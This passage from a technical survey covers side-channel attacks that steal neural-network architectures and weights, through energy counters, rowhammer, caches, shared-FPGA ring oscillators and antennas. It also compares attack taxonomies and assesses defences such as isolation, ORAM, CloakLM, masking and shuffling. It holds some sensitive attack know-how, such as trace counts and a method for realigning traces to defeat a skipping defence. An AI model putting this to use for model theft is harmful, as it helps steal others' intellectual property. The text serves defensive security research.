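The attack was much weaker on modified designs. Arefin and Serwadda trained a classifier on seven of the networks and tested whether it could match 32 variants to the right family. Its accuracy was at most 41 per cent, so a customer facing a new design would usually get the wrong answer.

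### Voltage sensors on shared FPGAs

Several tenants could each load their own design onto part of one FPGA. The designs would share no wires except the power supply. When one tenant's circuits switch many transistors at once, the voltage dips slightly across the chip, and circuits run more slowly at a lower voltage.

A tenant can detect when a neighbour's network is running by using a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. If the loop normally flips 1,000 times in a short interval, it might flip only 990 times while the network is busy. A series of these counts is a rough power trace, which the attacker can collect without physical access to the chip.

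Dubey and colleagues partly recovered the parameters of a binarised network on a remote FPGA, an attack that Oliynyk and colleagues list under hardware access. Binarised networks are good targets for a crude sensor because each weight has only two possible values, compared with 256 for an 8-bit weight.

Other attacks in this setting recovered a network's design. *Stealing Neural Network Structure through Remote FPGA Side-Channel Analysis* (Zhang, Yasaei and co-authors, 2021) collected power traces with sensors such as ring oscillators, according to Gao and colleagues. In 2022, Meyers, Gnad and Tahoori recovered a network's folding parameters, which describe how much the design reuses the same circuits for different parts of a layer.

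All these attacks need two tenants on one chip. Gao and colleagues noted in 2023 that cloud companies rented each FPGA to a single customer, so the threat was still hypothetical for commercial services.

### Signal, instrument or position

The class of an attack could depend on the kind of signal it uses, the instrument that measures the signal, or the attacker's position. These three criteria agree for a probe on a chip, but not for the attacks in this section.

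| Attack | Class by signal | Class by instrument | Class by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a microcontroller (CSI NN) | Hardware | Hardware | Hardware |
| DeepTheft | Hardware | Software | Software |
| Weights from ReLU energy | Hardware | Software | Software, as administrator |
| GPU-Z readings | Hardware | Software | Hardware |
| Binarised network on a shared FPGA | Hardware | Unclear | Software |

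It is unclear whether the instrument on the FPGA counts as hardware or software, because a ring oscillator is a physical circuit that the attacker installs by uploading a file. The attacker in the GPU-Z case owns the computer and could attach a probe, but uses a program instead. Someone else's program on the same computer might take the same readings, in which case the attack would also count as software access by position.

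*Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) classifies power attacks by whether the attacker collects the trace physically, through software or remotely. The remote category covers power changes observed indirectly, such as through timing, and a ring oscillator fits that description. Gao and colleagues instead classify attacks by whether the attacker has to be near the machine, which groups DeepTheft with the cache attacks.

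The choice of rule affects whether the attacks in the table contradict the survey's claim that software access reveals only a model's architecture. If attacks are classified by signal, they are all hardware attacks, so none contradicts the claim. If they are classified by the attacker's position, DeepTheft supports the claim, but the ReLU and FPGA attacks contradict it because their attackers obtained information about the weights by running code or loading a circuit.

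### Why a probe recovers more

*CSI Neural Network* measured a small device directly and recovered the network's weights as well as its architecture. DeepTheft recovered the architectures of much deeper networks but not their weights. This difference is mainly due to how often each instrument takes a reading.

| Instrument | Readings per second | What the readings distinguished |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own GPU readings | About 7 | Known language models |
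| GPU-Z | 100 | Ten known image networks |
| Intel energy counter, in DeepTheft | 1,000 | Layers and their settings |
| Magnetic sensor on a GPU cable | At least 47,000 | Layers and their settings |
| Oscilloscope on a microcontroller | 2.5 to 5 billion | Single instructions |

A processor running at 4 GHz goes through 4 million clock cycles in one millisecond. Even the fastest Intel counter, which updates 20,000 times a second, adds up the energy of 200,000 cycles per update. A layer can last long enough to show up in such readings, but a single multiplication cannot be distinguished within the total, and CPA needs a signal that depends on one weight at a time.

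Better analysis can partly make up for slow readings when the target is the architecture. DeepTheft, by Gao and colleagues, also tested its energy traces with Maia and colleagues' trace-labelling method, which was designed for the magnetic sensor. With 500 training networks, that method scored 54.5 per cent on the sequence of layers, while DeepTheft's own method scored 96.2 per cent.

Noise also limits what software can recover. An energy counter reports the total energy used by the cores or the memory, including energy used by other people's programs, whereas an attacker with a probe can search for the spot where the target's signal is clearest. The attacker loses some of that advantage when measuring from farther away, as Horvath and colleagues found with an antenna a metre from a GPU.

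Repetition can overcome both problems if the secret stays in use throughout. PLATYPUS recovered an AES key in 26 hours through software, while an earlier attack with an electromagnetic probe had needed 17 days of recording. The processor used the same 16-byte key for every block of data, so the key's small effect on power added up. But repeating a run of a neural network adds up the effects of millions of different weights. To isolate one neuron, Zhang, Ding and Fei had to make the processor repeat the same few instructions millions of times. An attacker who controls the operating system can do this, but an ordinary tenant cannot.

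## Other ways of dividing the same attacks

Other surveys sort side-channel attacks by what the attacker observes, where the attacker has to be, what they already know, or what kind of flaw they exploit. The resulting groups often differ from the software and hardware classes of Oliynyk and colleagues. DeepTheft uses a physical signal, but its attacker only runs code, so its class depends on which of the two a classification is based on.

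### What the attacker observes

Zhao and colleagues' survey also divides side channels into software and hardware, but by what is observed rather than by the attacker's access. Its software side channels show patterns of computation, such as cache use, memory accesses and running time. Its hardware side channels involve physical phenomena, such as power use, electromagnetic emissions and faults.

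Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for both classes, changing only the symbol for the signal, which is S in software attacks and H in hardware attacks. In both, the attacker looks for the candidate model whose signal is closest to the target's. Suppose the target gives readings of 3, 5 and 4, while one candidate gives 3, 4 and 4 and another gives 5, 5 and 2. The squared differences add up to 1 for the first candidate and 8 for the second, so the attacker prefers the first. The readings could be loading times or watts, so the formula can't be used to tell which class an attack belongs to.

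The definitions don't always place an attack in a single class. Zhao and colleagues list attacks on memory-access patterns in both classes, although the attacker learns much the same thing each time, namely which addresses the model uses. Similarly, *A Survey of Side-Channel Attacks in Context of Cache* (2023) lists timing attacks under both hardware and software.

Horváth and colleagues separate physical channels (timing, power and electromagnetic emissions) from logical ones such as memory-access patterns. Their review leaves out logical channels and faults. They count power use as physical when the attacker measures it with a probe, but as "non-physical" when a program reads it from the device's internal monitors, and they give DeepTheft as an example of the latter. They also treat reading data from a bus as non-physical, even though the attacker usually has to open the machine.

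### Where the attacker has to be

Gao and colleagues, who developed DeepTheft, compare eight attacks by whether the attacker needs physical proximity or physical access to the machine. All except Cache Telepathy, *DeepSteal* and DeepTheft do. This comparison therefore groups *DeepSteal* with a cache attack instead of with the hardware attacks.

The text accompanying the comparison splits "hardware access" into access to the machine and proximity to it, though the comparison itself puts both in one column. Attacks that read memory or bus traffic need access, while those that use magnetic or electromagnetic sensors need only proximity. The proximity group is still very broad. It includes both Clairvoyance, a 2022 attack that picked up a GPU's emissions from several metres away, and power measurements on small circuit boards, which normally require wiring equipment to the board.

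Mohammadi and colleagues divide attacks into physical and remote. They define physical attacks by direct access to the device, and include measuring a chip's emissions in a laboratory. This makes it hard to classify an attacker who measures emissions with an antenna behind a window, without direct access.

*Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (2016), an older paper on mobile devices, has a better category for attacks that use an antenna, because it distinguishes attackers in the vicinity from local and remote ones. It also separates passive from active attacks, and attacks that exploit physical properties from those that exploit logical ones.

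*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) grades attacks on devices such as smart cameras by how invasive they are.

| Level | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send inputs and read outputs |
| Software side channel | Also measure side effects such as response time |
| Physical side channel | Measure power or emissions nearby, without reaching the circuit board |
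| Board probing | Read signals on exposed wires, but not inside a chip |
| Invasive | Open the chip itself |

The scale roughly indicates cost and risk. Board probing leaves no sign of tampering, while invasive attacks usually require a specialised laboratory and may destroy several devices. Isakov and colleagues also sort attacks by goal, since an attacker may want to disable a device or corrupt its outputs instead of stealing its model.

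Some techniques don't fit a single level. Differential power analysis, the family of methods that includes CPA, may require removing a chip's packaging, which would make it invasive. The software level also covers attackers ranging from a customer who times replies over a network to a program that shares a cache with the model.

In the same survey, Isakov and colleagues make an early version of the claim that software access reveals only the architecture. They write that timing and cache channels "typically cannot reveal anything about the data being processed". "Typically" allows for exceptions, such as the processors that slow down for very small numbers.

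### What the attacker already knows

Position alone doesn't determine whether an attack is possible. The threat model of Horváth and colleagues lists what the attacker needs in every physical attack they review:

- to be near the device, which has no countermeasures
- to be able to record and analyse power or electromagnetic traces
- to have an identical device for practice

The attacker may also need to know something about the model. Seven of the 12 attacks that target only the architecture require the inputs and their dimensions, as do all 11 attacks on parameters. Seven of the parameter attacks also start from a known architecture, and the other four recover it during the attack. Two of the 11 also require the chip's hardware design.

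An attacker who is close enough to record a signal may still not meet these requirements. Someone with an antenna outside a server room won't know the inputs unless they can also send queries. They can buy the same type of graphics card to practise on, but not a chip that a company makes only for its own data centres.

Attacks that are otherwise similar can also differ in what the attacker already knows about the model. *DeepSteal* and *DeepTheft* both run from an ordinary program, but *DeepSteal* assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture, while *DeepTheft* tries to recover it.

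### Software attacks on hardware flaws

*Survey on Architectural Attacks* (Ghasempouri, Raik and colleagues, 2023), from universities in Delft and Tallinn, classifies attacks by both means and target. For example, a virus is a software attack on software, and fault injection with physical equipment is a hardware attack on hardware. The survey calls software attacks on hardware "architectural attacks", where "architectural" refers to the design of the computer, not the neural network.

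This avoids having to decide whether rowhammer is a software or a hardware attack. Cache attacks are in the same class, because they also use software to exploit the way hardware behaves. Ghasempouri and colleagues then sort the attacks by three further properties:

- the goal, which is to obtain intellectual property, change how a system functions, or steal or corrupt data
- the location of the weakness, in processing, memory or communication
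- the method, which is injection, manipulation or observation

One classification by attack goal lists rowhammer as an attack on a system's functions and describes it as having "no leakage behavior". *DeepSteal* contradicts this, because its attacker uses bit flips to infer a model's weights. A technique can serve more than one goal, so listing rowhammer under only one hides its use for stealing models. Model theft is also hard to classify by goal, because a model is both intellectual property and data.

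### Three cases under each scheme

The table applies these schemes to rowhammer as used in *DeepSteal*, the energy counter in *DeepTheft*, and the antenna in *Kraken*, which recorded a GPU from a metre away. Where a survey doesn't discuss a case, the table's entry is based on that survey's definitions.

| Scheme | What decides the class | Rowhammer | Energy counter | Antenna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
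| Oliynyk and colleagues | Access, but in practice often the type of leak | Hardware | Hardware | Hardware |
| Zhao and colleagues | What the attacker observes | Hardware | Hardware | Hardware |
| Horváth and colleagues | Physical or logical channel, passive or not | Excluded as a fault | Non-physical | Physical |
| Gao and colleagues | Need for proximity or access | Neither | Neither | Proximity |
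| Mohammadi and colleagues | Position and interference | Remote, active | Remote, passive | Physical, passive |
| *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* | Distance, interference and property | Remote, active, physical | Remote, passive, physical | Vicinity, passive, physical |
| Isakov and colleagues | Invasiveness | Physical side channel | Software side channel | Physical side channel |
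| Ghasempouri and colleagues | Means of attack and target | Architectural | Architectural | Outside the class |

The schemes largely agree on how to classify attacks that use an antenna, because the signal is physical, the antenna is a separate piece of equipment and the attacker is outside the machine. Ghasempouri and colleagues leave these attacks out because they aren't software attacks, which is consistent with the other schemes.

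The classifications differ most on the energy counter. Zhao and colleagues' definition groups it with the antenna because both measure physical effects. But they also describe power analysis as typically requiring proximity, which DeepTheft doesn't. Sanjaya and colleagues note that power attacks are more practical and easier to scale without this requirement. An owner who thinks of every power attack as a hardware attack might guard the server room and overlook the other programs on the server.

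Schemes that classify attacks by the attacker's position group energy-counter attacks with rowhammer attacks. This grouping correctly identifies who could carry out the attacks, but it doesn't reflect a large difference in their results. *DeepSteal* used rowhammer to recover many of a network's weight bits, while *DeepTheft* used the energy counter and recovered only architectures.

Isakov and colleagues mention rowhammer under physical side channels, a level they define by proximity to the device. This overstates the access required, because a rowhammer attacker only needs to run a program.

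### A version with three levels

One way to improve the two-class split is to divide hardware access into proximity and physical possession. This would give three levels, with DeepSteal and DeepTheft both at the software level.

The two experiments in *Kraken* show why the extra level is useful. In the close-range attack, Horvath and colleagues used infrared images of the bare chip to decide where to place their probe, and they recovered a complete layer of weights. In the other attack, they used an antenna that needed no contact with the GPU, but it gave only partial information about three weights. An attacker might be able to use the antenna from a neighbouring room, but would have to handle the device to use the probe.

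The boundary of "proximity" is harder to define. Physicists distinguish the near field around a source of radiation from the far field beyond it, and Horvath and colleagues give the usual formula for the boundary:

R = 2D² / λ

The far field begins at a distance of about 2D²/λ from the source, where D is the source's largest dimension and λ is the wavelength. At 2.5 GHz the wavelength is 12 cm, so the far field begins about 17 cm away if the radiating part is 10 cm across, and 1.5 metres away if it is 30 cm across. An antenna a metre away could therefore be in either the near field or the far field. For an owner, a more useful test is whether the attacker has to touch the device.

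Possession can also mean anything from handling a device to owning it. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who installs a probe on a portable ultrasound machine. The employee can handle the machine but doesn't own it, and probably couldn't keep it for the ten days of recording that BarraCUDA needed.

The levels aren't cumulative either, because an attacker with possession doesn't necessarily have software access. Someone who buys a locked camera can put a probe on it but may be unable to run a program on it. Horváth and colleagues suggest that an attacker with both kinds of access could get better results by combining methods, for example by recovering the architecture with a probe and then the parameters with software.

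### Position and signal together

A two-axis version would record both the attacker's position and the kind of signal, as *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* does for mobile devices.

| Attacker's position | Logical signal | Physical signal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code on the machine | Cache Telepathy | *DeepSteal*, DeepTheft |
| Nearby, without touching the device | – | *Kraken*'s antenna |
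| Handles the device | Addresses on a memory bus | BarraCUDA |

This table separates two questions that the terms "software" and "hardware" often combine. The rows show who could carry out an attack. The columns roughly indicate what it might reveal, because logical signals mostly reflect a model's operations, while physical signals can also depend on its weights.

The columns are only a rough guide. DeepSteal and DeepTheft share a cell, although only DeepSteal recovered weights. Neither axis records the instrument's sampling rate, which limited DeepTheft. Timing also needs a separate rule, since some surveys classify it as physical and others as logical.

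More axes would also leave few attacks in each class. Three positions and two kinds of signal make six classes, so the 20 entries in the table by Oliynyk and colleagues average just over three per class. Separating passive from active attacks would double the number of classes and lower the average to fewer than two. *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* itself leaves the distinction between physical and logical properties out of its section structure to keep the text readable.

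### The case for keeping two classes

Two classes, software access and physical access, are often enough to describe a realistic attacker. In *Cascade* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI systems with several components, the attacker runs programs on the same cloud hardware as the target but has no administrator rights. This attacker can use rowhammer and side channels accessible from software, but has no physical access and so can't carry out physical side-channel attacks. In *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) assume that the attacker has physical access to the device. These two threat models cover a cloud customer and the owner of a device.

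The classification by Oliynyk and colleagues also needs fewer changes than the disagreements suggest. Their table already has a column for the channel, which records much of what a second axis would add. The main problem is that the access column sometimes describes the attacker's position and sometimes the physical nature of the leak.

A better rule is to classify an attack as software whenever the attacker only needs to run code or load a design onto a shared chip. *DeepSteal* and the power attack on a remote FPGA would then move to the software class. The hardware class would still include both attacks that use an antenna in the next room and attacks that use a bus analyser inside the machine, so each hardware entry should also state whether the attacker has to touch the device.

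## Matching defences to the attacker's access

A model's owner has to work out what access an attacker could get before choosing a defence. Locking the server room doesn't stop a program that already runs on the server. Separating programs from one another may stop that kind of attack, but it doesn't stop a probe on the chip.

The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues is little help with this choice, because nearly all the defences it covers are against attackers who query the model. Adding noise to the answers, for example, does not hinder an attacker who reads the weights from a bus. Of the survey's nine methods, three detect theft: unique identifiers, watermarks and query monitoring. The other six aim to prevent it: simple measures such as returning only the winning category, training from scratch instead of adapting a public model, differential privacy (here, noise that blurs answers near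 the boundary between categories), altered inputs, altered outputs and changes to the model itself.

Watermarks and changes to the model may still help against side channels. A watermark, such as a secret set of inputs to which the model gives unusual answers, would survive in an exact copy however the thief obtained it, but the owner can check only copies that the thief makes available. The owner can also replace the model's architecture with a simpler one that behaves similarly, so a side-channel attacker would recover only the replacement. Oliynyk and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in defences designed for side channels and report that owners mainly rely on access control and on dedicated or well-isolated machines.

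### Keeping other programs away

The simplest defence against software access is to run the model on a machine that no other customer uses. This removes shared caches, competition for the GPU and rowhammer attacks by other customers, but the owner pays for capacity that may stand idle. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that large language models usually have servers to themselves already. Even then, another machine on the data centre's management network, or another customer's GPU on the same high-speed links, may be able to reach the model's memory.

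If customers do share a machine, cache partitioning can stop one program from evicting another's data by giving each its own part of the cache. Mohammadi and colleagues report that this disrupts Prime+Probe but takes extra memory and slows shared systems. Another option is to keep changing which part of the cache each address uses. They say this stops both Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload, but the claim about Flush+Reload is doubtful, because that attack removes shared code from the cache by its address and doesn't need to know where it is in the cache. Turning off page deduplication is a more direct defence against Flush+Reload.

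Providers can also watch for unusual rates of cache misses, which can signal an attack. Most such detectors were built to protect cryptographic software, and Mohammadi and colleagues leave using them to protect neural networks to future work.

Limits on power readings and performance counters stop attacks such as DeepTheft only if the provider closes every route to this data, including the gaps that DeepTheft found in the restrictions introduced after PLATYPUS. These limits do not affect an attacker who takes measurements with their own equipment.

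### Code that does the same work for every value

*TENNOR* (2026) defines a computation as oblivious if its memory accesses depend only on public information, such as the length of the input. Most of a neural network is already close to oblivious. *Privado* (2018) notes that fully connected and convolutional layers access memory in a fixed pattern, while ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps the largest number in each small area) may not. Their code can contain branches that access a location for some values and skip it for others.

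A programmer can remove such a branch by making the program do the same work in both cases. For ReLU, the program can compute

y = b × x

where b is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Inputs of 5 and −3 give 5 and 0, and the program performs the same steps for both.

Oblivious code protects weights and inputs but not the architecture, because layer sizes still determine the pattern of accesses, so Cache Telepathy would work just as well against it. On some processors, identical steps can also take different times depending on the values they process, so the owner would still have to treat subnormal numbers as zero and avoid hardware that skips zeros.

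### What encryption leaves visible

Encrypting the traffic between a processor and a GPU prevents an attacker from copying the weights in the way Hermes did, but addresses, times and volumes usually remain visible. For example, a layer with 128 filters of 3×3 and 64 input channels has 73,728 weights. At one byte each, the encrypted transfer is still about 73,728 bytes long, so an observer learns the layer's size. *Exploring Differential Obliviousness* (2019) gives the same warning about secure enclaves that use memory outside their protected area.

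Jain and colleagues put the added latency (the delay before an answer) from confidential computing on GPUs at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. The technique protects the links within one group of connected GPUs, but not ordinary network connections between racks. It leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, where the hardware only restricts who can read them. Attackers have also used memory interposers to steal the keys that prove a machine is protected.

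### Hiding the pattern of accesses

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) moves data around as a program uses it, so that an address no longer shows which item the program accessed. To do this, it has to touch many locations for each access. According to *Palermo* (2024), two classical designs, PathORAM and RingORAM, turn one access into an average of 576 and 470 accesses respectively in a 16-gigabyte memory. Hu and colleagues put the extra memory traffic at up to ten times and consider this impractical for GPUs. *NeuroUnlock* (2022) gives a similar factor for latency. These figures measure different kinds of overhead, but all are high for a network that reads millions or billions of weights in every run. ORAM hides only the addresses, so the total number of accesses can still indicate how much work the model does.

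*SparseLock* (2023) describes methods with less overhead, including shuffled addresses, fake accesses and a lightweight cipher that gives each address a random substitute. A fixed substitute alone would not hide when data is written and then read back. If the cipher always turns address 20 into 75, an observer still sees a write to 75 followed by a read from 75. Hua and colleagues used this pattern to find the boundaries between layers. Hu and colleagues found that fake traffic only slightly reduced the accuracy of their attack, and suggested faking these pairs of writes and reads instead.

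An owner can also disguise the network itself. NeurObfuscator splits and adds layers without changing the network's outputs. It runs a simulated side-channel attack on each disguised version and favours the versions that cause the most errors in the attack's results. The disguise may be reversible, since NeuroUnlock is a method for recovering the original architecture from the disguised one.

### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

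CloakLM protects a language model's weights without encrypting them. Jain and colleagues assume an attacker in the same data centre who can copy raw data from the PCIe bus or the GPU's memory, using a probe, another machine or another GPU. They also assume that the operating system, drivers and other software on the model's own server can be trusted. An attacker who controls that software could look up where each weight is stored.

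PyTorch normally stores weights in long, contiguous blocks of memory. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in two-megabyte pages. The GPU keeps track of the pages, so the model runs as usual. CloakLM also fills spare PCIe bus capacity with meaningless traffic.

To test this, the researchers copied GPU memory with an earlier attack called TunnelS, then tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in that time. A model of that size fills 32 pages of memory, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways.

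An attacker who knows that the target was adapted from a public model might not need to try every page order. Each page still holds about a million 16-bit weights, unencrypted and in their original order, so the attacker could compare it with the public weights to find where it belongs. Jain and colleagues did not test this.

In a software emulation of the Hermes attack, with no analyser attached to the bus, loading the layers in random order reduced the accuracy of a stolen two-category classifier from about 90 to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

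CloakLM did not measurably slow running models unless it rearranged the pages often. The extra bus traffic made start-up take 9 to 36 seconds longer for models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, and scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is unlikely to deter an attacker who has a day. CloakLM does not address attacks through caches, timing or power.

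### Splitting each value into random shares

Masking protects the calculation itself, which encryption can't do. It splits each secret value into random shares and calculates with the shares. Suppose a weight is 77 and the chip does arithmetic modulo 256, so that numbers start again from 0 after 255. The chip picks a random share, say 200, and the other share is 133, because 200 + 133 = 333, which is 77 modulo 256. To multiply the weight by 3, the chip multiplies each share by 3 and gets 88 and 143, which add up to the correct answer, 231.

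The chip picks new shares for every run, so the power used to process either share alone doesn't correlate with the weight. An attacker can still combine the signals from both shares, but this usually takes many more traces.

Addition and multiplication by a known number are easy to mask. ReLU is harder because it depends on the sign of the result, which neither share reveals. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) explains that arithmetic shares alone leak through the sign bit. Its design therefore splits every number bit by bit and builds the whole calculation from logic gates, with special circuits for the gates that would otherwise leak.

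Early designs show that masking can slow a network and enlarge its circuit. *MaskedNet* (2019) increased a network's running time from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles. It left one bit unmasked and relied on balancing that bit's power use, but the leak became detectable after about 40,000 traces on a low-noise test board. *BoMaNet* (2020) masked the entire network and added only 3.5 per cent to the running time, but increased the circuit's area 5.9-fold. Masking also leaves the size and order of the layers unchanged, so an attacker may still be able to read the architecture from a trace.

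### Shuffling, skipping and shielding

A chip that uses shuffling performs a layer's calculations in a random order on each run. If it shuffles 16 multiplications, the one an attacker wants occurs at a given moment in only one run out of 16. The correlation at that moment falls to about a sixteenth of its unshuffled value, and the attacker needs roughly 256 times as many traces. Adding up the signal over all 16 moments can reduce this to about 16 times as many.

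*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) recommends shuffling for small chips that perform fewer than 15 calculations at once. On larger chips, the other calculations running at the same time already add noise to the power signal, though a probe placed over one part of the chip may avoid much of it.

Defences that skip calculations at random can leave patterns that help an attacker. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) tested MACPruning, which always processes the important pixels of an image and randomly skips some of the others. On a small network with this protection, CPA recovered only 3 of 25 important weights from 50,000 traces. But important, skipped and other processed pixels each left a recognisable pattern in the trace. After the researchers used these patterns to sort and realign the traces, CPA recovered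 24 of the 25 weights. The researchers supplied the correct earlier weights at each step, and built their own version of MACPruning because its developers had not released the code.

Metal shields and filters reduce the signals that leave a device. Mohammadi and colleagues say they are expensive but have little effect on speed. A shield can protect a server from an antenna in the next room, but an attacker who owns a device can remove its shield.

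### Retrofitting protection to a finished chip

Sanjaya and colleagues group defences against power attacks by whether they apply to the algorithm, the logic or the circuit. Someone who buys a finished chip can't change its logic or circuits. Google's Edge TPU is even more restrictive because it runs only a fixed set of operations and has no conditional branch instruction.

In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian and colleagues work around this by changing how the owner trains the model. They assume an attacker who has the device, knows the architecture, can choose the inputs and records power or electromagnetic signals. The owner trains several versions of each layer, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every run. Training also uses random combinations so that any combination works, and an extra term in the training error makes the versions differ. Ten layers with two versions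 each give 2^10 = 1,024 possible networks.

To pick a version without a branch, the chip multiplies the chosen one by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results. For convolutional layers, it must first calculate every version's output, which takes time.

| Network | Layers protected | Versions | Accuracy | Running time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | Both | 2 | 96.6% → 97.2% | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
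| Small convolutional network | All | 2 | 72.4% → 71.9% | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| EfficientNet for the Edge TPU | First two | 3 | 87.4% → 87.1% | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

Kurian and colleagues measured the remaining leakage with a standard test that compares traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f² / N_f + σ_r² / N_r)

Here μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and N the number of traces, with f for fixed inputs and r for random ones. A score above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage. Switching between versions increases the variance, which lowers the score.

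With 100,000 traces, two versions reduced the peak score of the digit classifier's second layer from 312 to 101, but the first layer's peak fell only from 155 to 152. The researchers attribute the first layer's high score to the inputs, which this defence does not hide. Eight versions that differed more from each other brought most of the second layer's scores below 4.5, although the peak stayed slightly above that. The first layer's peak was still 42.

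The test with eight versions used only 20,000 traces, which by itself would lower the scores by a factor of about 2.2. An attacker can record far more. BarraCUDA needed up to 20 million traces, and a leak that scores 4.5 with 20,000 traces would score about 142 with that many. The test detects leaks but doesn't show whether an attacker can recover weights from them, and Kurian and colleagues did not try to do so on the protected networks. An attacker might also find a way to tell which version ran and sort the traces accordingly, much as Casalino and colleagues did with skipped pixels.

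### A model on a shared cloud GPU

Suppose a company runs a language model on a cloud GPU that other customers can also use. Several kinds of attacker could reach it.

| Attacker | Access | Defences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the GPU or server | Software | A dedicated machine, or else memory error correction, separate caches and limits on counters and power readings |
| Another machine or GPU in the data centre | Software, over shared links | Network isolation, confidential computing, CloakLM |
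| Technician with a bus analyser | Possession | Encrypted links, attestation, control over who can open the server |
| Someone nearby with an antenna | Proximity | Distance and shielding |

Other customers who share the machine are the most urgent concern, because GPUBreach needed only an ordinary program. CloakLM would probably not have stopped that attack, since an attacker who can read all of the GPU's memory may also find the tables that show where each page is stored. Renting a dedicated machine removes this threat because no other customer can run programs on it.

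Confidential computing is the next priority, and the company can combine it with CloakLM. The company still has to trust the people who can open the server. Masking matters much less here because attacks from a distance, such as Kraken's, have revealed very little about the weights.

### A model inside a customer's camera

When a company sells a smart camera, the buyer gets physical possession of the model and can spend as long as they like attacking it.

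| Attacker | Access | Defences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's owner | Possession | Encrypted storage and memory, a masked chip or several versions of each layer |
| Someone who breaks in over the internet | Software | Running only approved programs, limits on counters and power readings |
| Someone nearby with an antenna | Proximity | Shielding, though this attacker could simply buy a camera |

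Dedicated machines and cache partitioning add little, because the camera has no other tenants. Encrypting the weights comes first, since reading them unencrypted from storage or a bus is much easier than inferring them from power consumption. Qaiss and colleagues know of no power attack that has extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from a device like this, so extracting the full model is hard for an owner who can't read the weights directly. An approximate copy is easier to make, however, and may be enough for a competitor.

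Masking and multiple versions don't hide the architecture, so the company should assume that a determined owner can learn it, and should concentrate on protecting the weights. It can also make inputs harder to control. CPA needs known inputs, and the strongest attacks on GPUs set individual input values to zero, which is difficult when the input comes through a camera lens. An owner could replace the image sensor with a circuit that supplies chosen values, unless the chip checks that its images come from the original sensor.

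Whether the company can protect the calculation may depend on how fast the device needs to run. In the Edge TPU tests, protecting two layers of EfficientNet increased the time per image from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds. That would cut a camera's rate from 51 images a second to 16.
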